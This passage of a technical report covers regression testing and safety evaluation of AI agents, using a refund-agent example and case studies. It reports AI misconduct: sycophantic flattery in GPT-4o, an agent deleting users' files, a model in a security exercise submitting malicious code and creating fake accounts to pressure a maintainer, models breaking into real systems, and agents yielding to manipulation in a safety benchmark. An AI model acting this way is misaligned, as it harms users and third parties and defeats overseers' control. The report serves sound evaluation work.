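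None of these rules suits forbidden actions. One transcript showing the agent paying $150 without an employee's approval is enough to block the version, whatever its average score, once someone confirms that the grader read the transcript correctly. The violation must still count if the agent behaves properly on a retry. The team doesn't need to test whether violations have become significantly more frequent, and such a test would find no difference if version A made unapproved payments at the same rate.

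False alarms also become more likely when a team tests many groups of tasks. With 20 independent groups, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Holm correction, which Bhardwaj uses, reduces the overall chance to at most 5%. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit.

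The correction makes the tests less sensitive. If the refund team's 200 tasks divide into 20 groups of ten, the first limit is 0.25%, and B would have to break all ten tasks in a group for McNemar's test to give a p-value that low. Without the correction, six breakages and no fixes would be enough. For groups this small, it makes more sense to treat a bad result as a reason to test further. If B breaks six gift refunds and fixes none, the team can write 40 new gift tasks, run both versions on them, and apply a single test to the results with no correction.

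The gate itself also needs testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, and it uses limits fixed in advance, a practice adopted from an earlier method. The refund team could run version A through its gate 20 times and count how often the gate blocks it. The team could then delete the prompt's instruction about partial returns and check that the gate blocks the damaged version.

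### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

A team that checks an ordinary test after every few trials, and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 5%, will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a low p-value. Sequential tests avoid this by setting stricter stopping limits, so the team can safely check after every trial. *AgentAssay* uses a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s.

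Suppose the refund team is content with a 90% success rate and wants to catch a fall to 80%. It keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each pass subtracts 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8, and each failure adds 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1, so one failure cancels about six passes. The test ends when the total falls to −2.25, and the team accepts the version, or when it rises to 2.89, and the team rejects it. Those limits correspond to a 5% risk of rejecting a good version and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. The team would accept a version that starts with 20 straight passes and reject one that starts with five straight failures.

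A version with a true rate of either 90% or 80% would need about 54 trials on average. A test of fixed size would need about 100 for the same error rates, so stopping early cuts the number of trials by nearly half. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 52 trials for the 90% case and 34 for the 80% case, but the paper's formulas give about 54 for the 80% case, not 34.

The paper reports a larger reduction in trials, 78%, from its experiments. Across four models and three kinds of work (online shopping, customer support and writing code), the sequential test stopped after 22 trials, while the fixed test used 100. However, every agent passed every trial, so the sequential test stopped at the same point each time. The experiments therefore show how quickly the method accepts a perfect agent, but not how well it detects a fall in the pass rate. Bhardwaj describes tests with deliberately damaged agents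 as still in preparation.

*AgentAssay* also compares "fingerprints" of the agent's behaviour, such as its number of steps and output length. These detected 86% of the behavioural changes in the experiment, while the pass rate detected none. But a change in behaviour, such as shorter replies, is not necessarily a regression. The advertised saving of 100% comes from analysing old recordings without running the agent, but recordings of version A can't show what version B's model will do.

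The paper's rule for comparing two versions also has a problem. It declares a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least as large as the smallest drop the team cares about. The second condition is meant to prevent alarms over trivial changes. But if that smallest drop is 10 points and the true drop is exactly 10, the observed drop will be below 10 about half the time, so the rule will miss the regression at least about half the time. This contradicts the paper's stated guarantee of detecting such a drop with at least the chosen power, which is 90% in its examples. A team that wants both conditions should set the second threshold well below the drop it needs to catch.

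The sequential test assumes that trials are independent and that the success rate stays constant. Bhardwaj acknowledges that a provider may reuse stored replies to identical requests, or update the model in the middle of a test. To avoid stored replies, Bhardwaj suggests varying the temperature between trials, but this means testing a mixture of slightly different agents. If the trials use different tasks, the team should also shuffle their order, because a test that starts with the easy tasks may accept a version before reaching the hard ones. The test also compares B with a fixed target instead of with A, so it loses the benefit of pairing.

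### Looking for damage in groups of tasks

The average score can rise while performance on one kind of task declines, so Ma and colleagues proposed setting thresholds for slices of related cases. Single cases change too often to be useful alarms, since 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong across the updates in their study. The overall score changes too little, and a developer can't use it to locate the problem.

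Their results on 174 GitHub discussions show how unevenly regressions can be distributed. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the regressions. Within the toxic group, discussions about politics made up 25.7% of cases and 33.3% of regressions. Random variation doesn't explain all the regressions. The researchers ran each model 20 times per comment, and 63.8% of the regressions occurred where the model had given the same answer every time, so a team that watched only its unstable tasks would have missed most of them.

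Ma and colleagues could form their slices because the people who collected the discussions had labelled them by topic and severity. *CASPER* tries to form slices automatically when there are no such labels, and tests this method on SWE-bench Verified with the coding agent mini-SWE-agent. It uses the old version's logs to calculate ten measures of how the agent worked, such as the share of steps spent testing or how often the agent edited the same file. A search program then looks for groups of roughly 5 to 19 tasks in which these measures are similar and the agent either mostly passes or mostly fails.

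After a change to the agent, *CASPER* runs a few representative tasks from each slice. It uses a model trained on the old logs to estimate how much more likely failure has become, then ranks the slices so that the team can test the most suspicious ones first. This ranking found regressed slices sooner than a random order, but random order is a weak baseline, and a team would want to know whether the ranking also beats an engineer's guess.

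The data behind the experiment make the case for slices more directly than the ranking does.

| Change to the agent | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

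Even the second prompt change, which raised the score by almost 25 points, left a fifth of the slices worse. But the researchers count any increase in a slice's failure rate as a regression, so one extra failure in a ten-task slice is enough. Suppose that rerunning an unchanged agent breaks 5% of tasks and fixes another 5%. More than a quarter of ten-task slices would then get worse. Some of the regressions in the table may come from this kind of random variation, and a threshold like the one Ma and colleagues proposed would remove many of them.

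The refund team does not need a search program to find groups of tasks, because it already knows the kinds of request it handles. An engineer who sees that "gift refunds" got worse knows where to look, but may not if the group is a set of tasks with similar step counts. The team should choose the groups before the run, because anyone who sorts through 14 broken tasks afterwards will find something that several of them share.

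### Failures caused by the test machine

McNemar's test assumes that chance affects each task separately, but a slow server can affect many at once. Suppose eight of the 14 tasks B broke timed out during the same 20-minute slowdown. Without those eight, B broke six tasks and fixed six, so the four-point fall disappears. The p-value doesn't show that the eight failures shared a cause. Jarmak cites a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych in which up to 26% of comparisons between two identical systems looked significant at the 5% level, because a single score from each system didn't show how much scores vary between runs.

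If a team runs all of A's trials on Monday and all of B's on Tuesday, a slowdown on one day can look like a difference between the versions. If the team alternates between them, a slowdown affects both about equally. The team should also rerun A, the old version, instead of relying on last month's score, since servers, tools and simulated customers may have changed. When A fails tasks it used to pass, Jarmak would block the release until someone finds out why, because A is no longer a stable baseline.

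Memory and time limits can favour one version even when the test machines are working normally. Version B might load a customer's whole order history where A loaded a single order. On a test machine with little memory, B's lookup then crashes for customers who have ordered often, although the live servers have enough memory. B's newer model may also take longer and exceed a five-minute limit that the live service doesn't have. The simplest precaution is to give the test the same limits as the live service. If customers do give up after five minutes, a timeout at that point is a real failure.

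Jarmak recommends recording infrastructure failures separately. These failures still hold up the release but don't count against the new version, B. However, someone may look through B's failures afterwards and excuse the inconvenient ones. A fairer rule, written down beforehand, is to rerun both versions on every task where either one crashed or timed out. If the crash recurs only under B, it counts as B's failure, since an agent that needs too much memory would have the same trouble in the shop.

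### What the record of a result must contain

Someone who reads the result six months later should be able to repeat the comparison and check the decision. Jarmak recommends identifying every part of the tested system, because the model's name alone leaves out most of what teams change. Assuming that nothing crashed and that the tasks are unrelated to each other, the record for the comparison of A and B might look like this.

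| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | For A and B: exact model name, settings, prompt, tools and harness code |
| Tasks | Second held-out set, 200 tasks, no related groups, first use |
| Earlier attempts | Number of other prompts or models scored on these tasks: none |
| Trials | One per task and version, alternating, with dates |
| Graders | Version of the grading code; the LLM judge's model, prompt and measured error rates |
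| Environment | Software image, memory limit, time limit; crashes and timeouts: none |
| Rule fixed before the run | Release B if the 95% interval lies above −3 points and no forbidden action occurs |
| Retries | None allowed |
| Results | Both pass 166, both fail 14, B breaks 14, B fixes 6 |
| Change | −4.0 points, standard error 2.2, interval −8.3 to +0.3 |
| Forbidden actions | None in 400 transcripts |
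| Decision | Inconclusive; B not released |

The four counts in the results row are more useful than the two scores, because the scores don't show how many results changed. If A passed 180 tasks and B passed 172, B could have broken eight tasks and fixed none, giving a p-value of 0.008, or broken 28 and fixed 20, giving a p-value of about 0.3. The team should also keep the result and transcript for every task, so that a later reader can regroup the tasks or correct a faulty grade.

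The record covers only the configuration it names. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats such evidence as open to doubt after any change to the prompt, the model or a tool, and calls for retesting whatever the change affects. If the provider doesn't offer a fixed version of the model, only the dates in the record indicate which model the team tested.

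## Regressions that passed the tests

Several AI companies have described changes that passed their tests but made a product worse. Because the companies are describing their own mistakes, their accounts are probably more reliable about dates and mechanisms than about motives.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model. The model itself did not change, and companies that pay for direct access to it were unaffected.

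On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic thought the speed was worth the loss. Internal evaluations had therefore caught this problem, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that they caught none of the three.

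Users disagreed, so Anthropic first made the setting easier to find. Most people still stayed on the default, and on 7 April, after 34 days, the company reversed the change. A slightly lower average can include a large fall on the hardest problems, where people most want a strong model. Anthropic doesn't break the scores down, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Claude Code sends the conversation so far with every request, and Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy so that the next request costs less. The servers delete this copy after a period of inactivity. Anthropic therefore decided that when a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code would remove the model's old reasoning from the conversation once, leaving less text to reprocess.

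Because of a bug, it removed the reasoning on every later turn as well. The model kept working with only its latest block of reasoning and no record of why it had made its earlier edits. Each removal also changed the conversation, so the cached copy no longer matched. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by staff. It did no harm until a session had been idle for an hour, and evidently no test continued a session for several turns after such a break. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff. One, on how servers queue messages, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public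 version. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic released the fix on 10 April, after 15 days.

Anthropic calls these idle sessions a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports having 11 open and probably spending more time in them than in new sessions. Willison may be an unusually heavy user, but leaving a session idle over a long lunch was enough to trigger the bug.

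The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that Claude Code gives the model. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic wrote it because Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy, and released it with the model on 16 April. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. While investigating the earlier complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction in place, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

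Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or the margin of error behind the 3% drop. A drop in one of many evaluations may be due to chance, and the agreement between the two models is weaker confirmation than it seems because both attempted the same tasks. But deleting one sentence had almost no downside, so weak evidence was enough to justify it. Anthropic released the instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users had never used the model without it, which made the damage harder for them to notice.

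The first two problems overlapped from 26 March to 7 April and affected different groups of users. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

### An update that users liked

A year earlier, OpenAI had released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

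The model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI favoured the positive test results over their impressions and released the update.

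A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it by their approval, so adding participants would only have made the measurement of the wrong quantity more precise. The refund team would make the same mistake if it chose between versions by customer ratings, because few customers give a bad rating to an agent that overpays them.

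OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure was serious.

OpenAI has since promised to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the numbers look good. The more often testers raise false alarms, the more good updates this rule could block. The company doesn't report how many earlier updates felt slightly off to someone but turned out fine.

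### Faults in the servers

A model can also get worse when nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the harness. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the servers that ran its models in August and September 2025.

The longest of these regressions began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. Some had far more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September.

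The second fault, from 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens, which returned wrong results only under certain conditions, such as when the server processed particular numbers of requests together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

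Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small "canary" groups before wider release. It says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged run could still pass. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

Running more trials would have been a very inefficient way to find the routing fault. If an agent succeeds 20 percentage points less often on the wrong servers, and 0.8% of requests are affected, its overall success rate falls by only 0.16 points. A paired test would need roughly 300,000 tasks to detect that reliably. Testers who sent tasks directly to each kind of server would need only a few dozen to show the 20-point difference.

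OpenAI did something similar a few weeks later, after complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that engineers ran evaluations on every type of hardware and removed some older machines that gave slightly worse results. They also found a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but no single large cause for the complaints. During the investigation, OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers. The following April, Anthropic made the weaker promise that more of its staff would use the public build.

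### A warning published before release

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes complaints from three developers who lost files or data while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026. In one case the agent ran destructive tests that emptied a database's tables, and in another it deleted almost everything on investor Matt Shumer's Mac.

According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), this most often happened when the user had given Codex full access to the computer, without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions. The model tried to make a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, a setting that normally points to the user's personal files, and then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

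OpenAI had already measured this sort of behaviour. The *GPT-5.5 system card*, for the previous model, includes a test of whether the model avoids accidental destructive actions and preserves users' changes. The *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that the new model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, though rates were still low. OpenAI therefore knew about the regression in general terms and accepted it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the company called the deletions extremely rare but said they shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode, and began adding safeguards.

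### Why the tests missed them

The cases have different causes and need different remedies. The checks and costs in this table are estimates made with hindsight.

| Fault | Main cause | Check that would probably have caught it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | Known trade-off, judged wrongly | Fix the largest acceptable loss on hard tasks in advance, then try the change on a few users | Slow replies for everyone else while the trial runs |
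| Caching bug | No task for the behaviour, and staff used a different build | A stubbed test of a resumed session, run on the public build | A few hours to write, seconds to run |
| Length limit | Too few tasks, or the wrong kind | A broad suite for each model, run with and without the new line | Perhaps 860 paired tasks to find a 3-point drop |
| Sycophantic update | No task for the behaviour, and a warning overruled | Prompts to which flattery is the wrong answer, and a rule that testers' doubts delay release | Days to write, and some good releases held up |
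| Misrouted requests | Noisy tests that missed the affected servers | The same tasks sent to every kind of live server | The cost of one suite for each kind |
| Deleted files | Known trade-off, judged wrongly | Approval for any deletion outside the project folder | More interruptions for users |

A programmer can test for the caching bug without a live model or an hour's wait by scripting the model's replies, moving the test clock forward 61 minutes and sending three more messages. The third request to the model should still contain the reasoning from the first two replies. The refund team needs a similar test for a customer who sends an order number, leaves and returns after dinner.

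Running that test on the public build might still miss the bug, because the change to the display suppressed it there too. Testing every combination of experiments is impossible, since 60 on-off settings allow more than a billion billion combinations. Removing settings is more practical, and OpenAI removed over 60 of them during the Codex investigation. The refund team should at least run its final test with the exact settings customers will get, and avoid starting other experiments that week.

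Anthropic's account of the length limit doesn't make clear whether the first tests had too few trials or lacked the right tasks. These problems need different fixes, because more trials of an easy task won't reveal a fault that appears only on hard ones. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. A small team can't afford that for every small edit and will have to save the broader evaluations for release candidates.

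If testers' doubts can delay a release, the delay needs a limit, or one uneasy tester could block every release. The refund team could let any tester hold version B for two days while someone writes about 20 tasks to test the doubt and runs both versions on them. If a tester felt that B gave in too easily, the tasks would have increasingly angry customers insist on refunds they aren't owed. Twenty tasks can reveal only a large difference, but OpenAI's testers apparently noticed a large one.

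Some behaviour is so odd that no sensible team would have written a test for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and staff investigated only because users found the model overfamiliar and a safety researcher had noticed the mentions of goblins and gremlins. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training rewarded such metaphors. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit had also spread to responses without it. A mostly harmless quirk like this doesn't justify a test in advance, but a team can find it by monitoring the agent after release.

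### Watching the agent after release

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and a fault raises the share of wrong refunds from 4% to 8%, which adds about 13 mistakes a day. The table shows roughly how long each method would take to detect the fault and how many extra mistakes the fault would have caused by then.

| Method | Time to detect | Extra wrong refunds by then |
|---|---|---|
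| Shadow run on all requests | 1.5 days | None |
| Release to 5% of customers, with every conversation checked | 14 days | 9 |
| Daily run of the 50 regression tasks | 2 days | 29 |
| 20 random transcripts checked each day | 12 days | 150 |
| User reports | Days to weeks | 13 a day |

*Pinning the model version* prevents silent model changes but detects nothing, so it isn't in the table. It wouldn't have prevented the Claude Code problems or the 2025 server faults, because the model version didn't change in either case. A team that buys a complete agent should also pin the version of that software, if the supplier allows it.

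In a *shadow run*, version A serves the customers while version B receives copies of their requests and works in a sandbox, where its refunds aren't real. Employees then read the cases in which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 10% of requests, about 480 requests would usually be enough to detect the fault, and employees would have to read about 48 of them. The main expenses are the employees' time and a second model bill. Customers reply only to A, so if B asks for a postcode where A asked for an order number, B gets no answer. This makes the comparison less useful as a conversation gets longer.

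A *staged rollout* gives B to a small share of customers first. At 5%, B handles about 17 requests a day, so the team needs two weeks to collect the roughly 230 that would usually reveal the fault. Waiting is worthwhile because some faults take a long time to notice. If only the accountants can spot a wrong refund, and they check at the end of the month, a full release would cause 400 extra mistakes and a 5% release about 20. But a staged rollout depends on a good measure of harm. OpenAI tried the sycophantic model on a small group and got a favourable result, and Anthropic's canary groups didn't stop the server faults.

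A *small daily suite* is the best protection against silent changes by a provider, because the team reruns the same tasks on an agent it hasn't touched. The runs must take the same route through the live service as customers' requests. The two-day estimate assumes that the fault affects the 50 tasks as much as ordinary requests and that three failures in one day raise an alarm. With that threshold, an unchanged agent that passes each task 99% of the time would cause a false alarm about once every ten weeks. Grading one trial of each task would cost about $4 a day at the LLM-judge price that Hasan and colleagues cite, not including the cost of running the agent.

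User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they are slow and ambiguous. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within two days of finishing the rollout. Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often prove unfounded, which helps explain why companies hesitate. Reports are more useful when the team can trace them. The Codex engineers linked each complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer, and were soon sorting more than 100 a day.

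The refund team's reports will also include more underpayments than overpayments. Dana will write in if the agent refunds $25 for a $60 jacket, but probably not if it refunds $85. When an agent works inside an automated process, nobody may be checking its work. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who warned that in such pipelines a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

*Transcript sampling* can find mistakes that nobody complains about. If employees read 20 random transcripts a day, a new kind of mistake that affects 1% of requests will appear in the sample after about five days on average. By then, about 17 customers will have encountered it. The team should tell customers that staff may read their conversations.

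Code can check every transcript for simple changes in behaviour using little compute. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 recorded sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first. A count like this can't show whether a change is bad, but the team can use it to choose which transcripts to read. For the refund agent, useful daily measures include the average refund, the number of refunds per order and the share of cases passed to employees. It is also worth tracking how much text the model processes per conversation, since the caching bug seems to have increased it.

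A detected fault keeps harming customers until the team restores the old version. The refund team should therefore keep version A ready to run and check that the provider won't retire A's model during the rollout. Switching back prevents further mistakes, but to correct refunds that B has already paid, the team needs a record of which version handled each order.

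## What a passing suite shows about safe behaviour

In the comparison of the two refund agents, version B took no forbidden action in any of its 200 trials. For example, it never paid a refund before checking who the customer was, and it never showed one customer's order to another. This does not show that it will break no rules in the shop, because 200 trials are too few to reveal rare violations. Inferring safe behaviour in the shop from a passing suite also has other weaknesses, which remain however many trials the team runs.

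### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a fraction *p* of requests. The chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, the team sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if an agent commits no violations in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the limit is 1%. For version B's 200 trials it is 1.5%, which would mean up to 150 violations a month among the shop's 10,000 refund requests.

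The true violation rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a low rate can still do harm at scale. An agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 tasks has a 97% chance of passing 300 trials. If a large company runs that agent on 100,000 tasks a day, the agent will break the rule about ten times a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Violations a day at that limit, with 100,000 tasks a day |
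|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every ten days |

The limit applies to new requests only if the trials use different tasks. Suppose the team gets its 300 trials by running 30 tasks ten times each, and 5% of all requests contain some detail that always makes the agent break a rule. There is a 21% chance that none of the 30 tasks contains such a detail, and repeating the tasks doesn't change that. The 300 trials limit the average violation rate to 1% on those 30 tasks, but only to about 10% on new ones. The 1% limit would also hold for new tasks if violations were equally likely on every task, but the team can't tell whether they are from a record without violations. The 50 regression tasks give no limit for new requests, because they aren't a sample of ordinary requests.

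A trial also counts as evidence only if the agent had an opportunity to break the rule. In Dana's jacket task, the agent can see another customer's order. If 40 of the 200 tasks are like this, version B's clean record contains only 40 tests of the privacy rule, and the limit for such requests is about 7%. Imperfect grading also weakens the evidence. If a grader detects only 70% of violations, 300 apparently clean trials give a limit of 1.4% instead of 1%.

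### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever show that software is this dependable.

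They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate beforehand and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. For even odds of another billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it run perfectly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

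For the refund agent, the formula gives a 50% chance that 300 clean trials will be followed by 300 clean requests, and a 3% chance that they will be followed by 10,000, a month's worth. This is probably too pessimistic, because few teams start with no knowledge of their agent. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that strong prior confidence itself needs evidence. In one of their examples, an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to end up expecting a million hours without failure must have expected roughly that many before testing.

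A history of safe releases is limited evidence that the next one will be safe. If the team has released five versions without a safety incident, and treats each release as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, the chance that the sixth will also be safe is 6/7, or 86%. Version B also has a new model, so the record of the earlier five may not apply to it.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testing tends to reveal the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. If the refund team finds one violation in 300 trials and rewrites the prompt, it can't count the 299 clean trials as evidence about the new agent, because the old agent ran them.

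The authors accept that testing can support more modest targets, and many agents need nothing stricter. The shop might tolerate one privacy violation per 10,000 requests. Testing for that rate would take about 30,000 trials without a violation. Grading those with an LLM judge would cost about $2,400 at the price that Hasan and colleagues cite, plus the cost of running the agent. That is a lot for a small shop but not for a large company. An agent that can delete a hospital's records must fail much less often, and testing alone may never show that it does.

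All these calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

### Conditions missing from the suite

The suite has no task for a question the shop has never settled, such as whether a customer can send a refund to a flood-relief charity instead of the original card. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) describes this as a mismatch between ordinary testing, which assumes explicit requirements, and goals such as "escalate appropriately", which depend on context. Adding tasks will cover more situations, but the team can't calculate how many it has missed.

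The violation rate in a random sample of requests is a misleading guide to what an attacker can achieve, because most customers aren't trying to cause a violation and an attacker searches for requests that will. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then repeat the successful request or share it. Passing a suite of last year's attacks shows that the agent resists those attacks, but the next attacker can read about the defences and try something else.

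The agent's permissions may change after the test. If the shop gives version B a tool for changing the card on a customer's account, none of the 200 clean trials will have tested that tool. There also seems to be little research on such changes. Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern, and found 105 on behaviour but only 14 on whether validation holds up over time. They didn't judge the papers' quality, but even 14 good ones seem unlikely to be enough.

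An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows that a model's test results can depend on what it has access to. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which was then normal for AISI's cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. If AISI had run the same exercise offline,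 the model couldn't have taken these actions, and the results would have shown no misconduct against real targets.

A team may also be wrong about what access an agent has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a group of transcripts that this search missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to break into a real system.

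Agents that are safe individually may behave worse in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied software and consulting tasks and traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help. If the refund shop adds a second agent to approve the first one's payments, each may rely on the other to check the warehouse record, and testing them separately can't reveal this.

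Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which such agents often failed together, so multiplying their individual failure rates would underestimate how often both fail. If each agent misses 1% of wrong refunds, the pair misses 0.01% if their errors are independent, but 1% if they always miss the same ones. The paper also cites evidence that in some hierarchies, passing work down through more agents increased authorisation violations even as more of the work got done.

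### OpenAgentSafety

Ordinary requests seldom give an agent a reason to misbehave, so researchers build benchmarks that do. In *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) wrote 80 tasks by hand and used GPT-4o to vary the social setting. After they had checked every task, the benchmark had 356. The tasks cover eight kinds of risk, including data loss, privacy breaches and financial loss. The agent works in a sandbox with a real command line, file system and web browser, plus local copies of websites for sharing files and managing code. It can also message simulated colleagues and customers.

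In some tasks the user means well, but the easiest way to do the job is unsafe. In others, a colleague or customer of a well-meaning user tries to manipulate the agent, and in the rest the user openly asks for something harmful. In one task, which closely resembles the refund team's problem, a customer without authorisation persuasively asks for a large discount, and some models granted it. In another, several models made a private code repository public at the request of an employee who had been fired.

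Each task has two graders. A script checks the final state of the environment, for instance whether a protected file has been deleted. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, reads the transcript and can also catch unsafe actions that the agent attempted but didn't complete. The researchers tested seven models with the OpenHands agent harness.

| Model | Stopped before the risky point | Unsafe, according to the judge | Unsafe, according to the script | Judge passed it, script found harm |
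|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 49% | 49% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 51% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 53% | 52% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 62% | 32% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 63% | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 66% | 33% | 6% |
| o3-mini | 43% | 73% | 32% | 7% |

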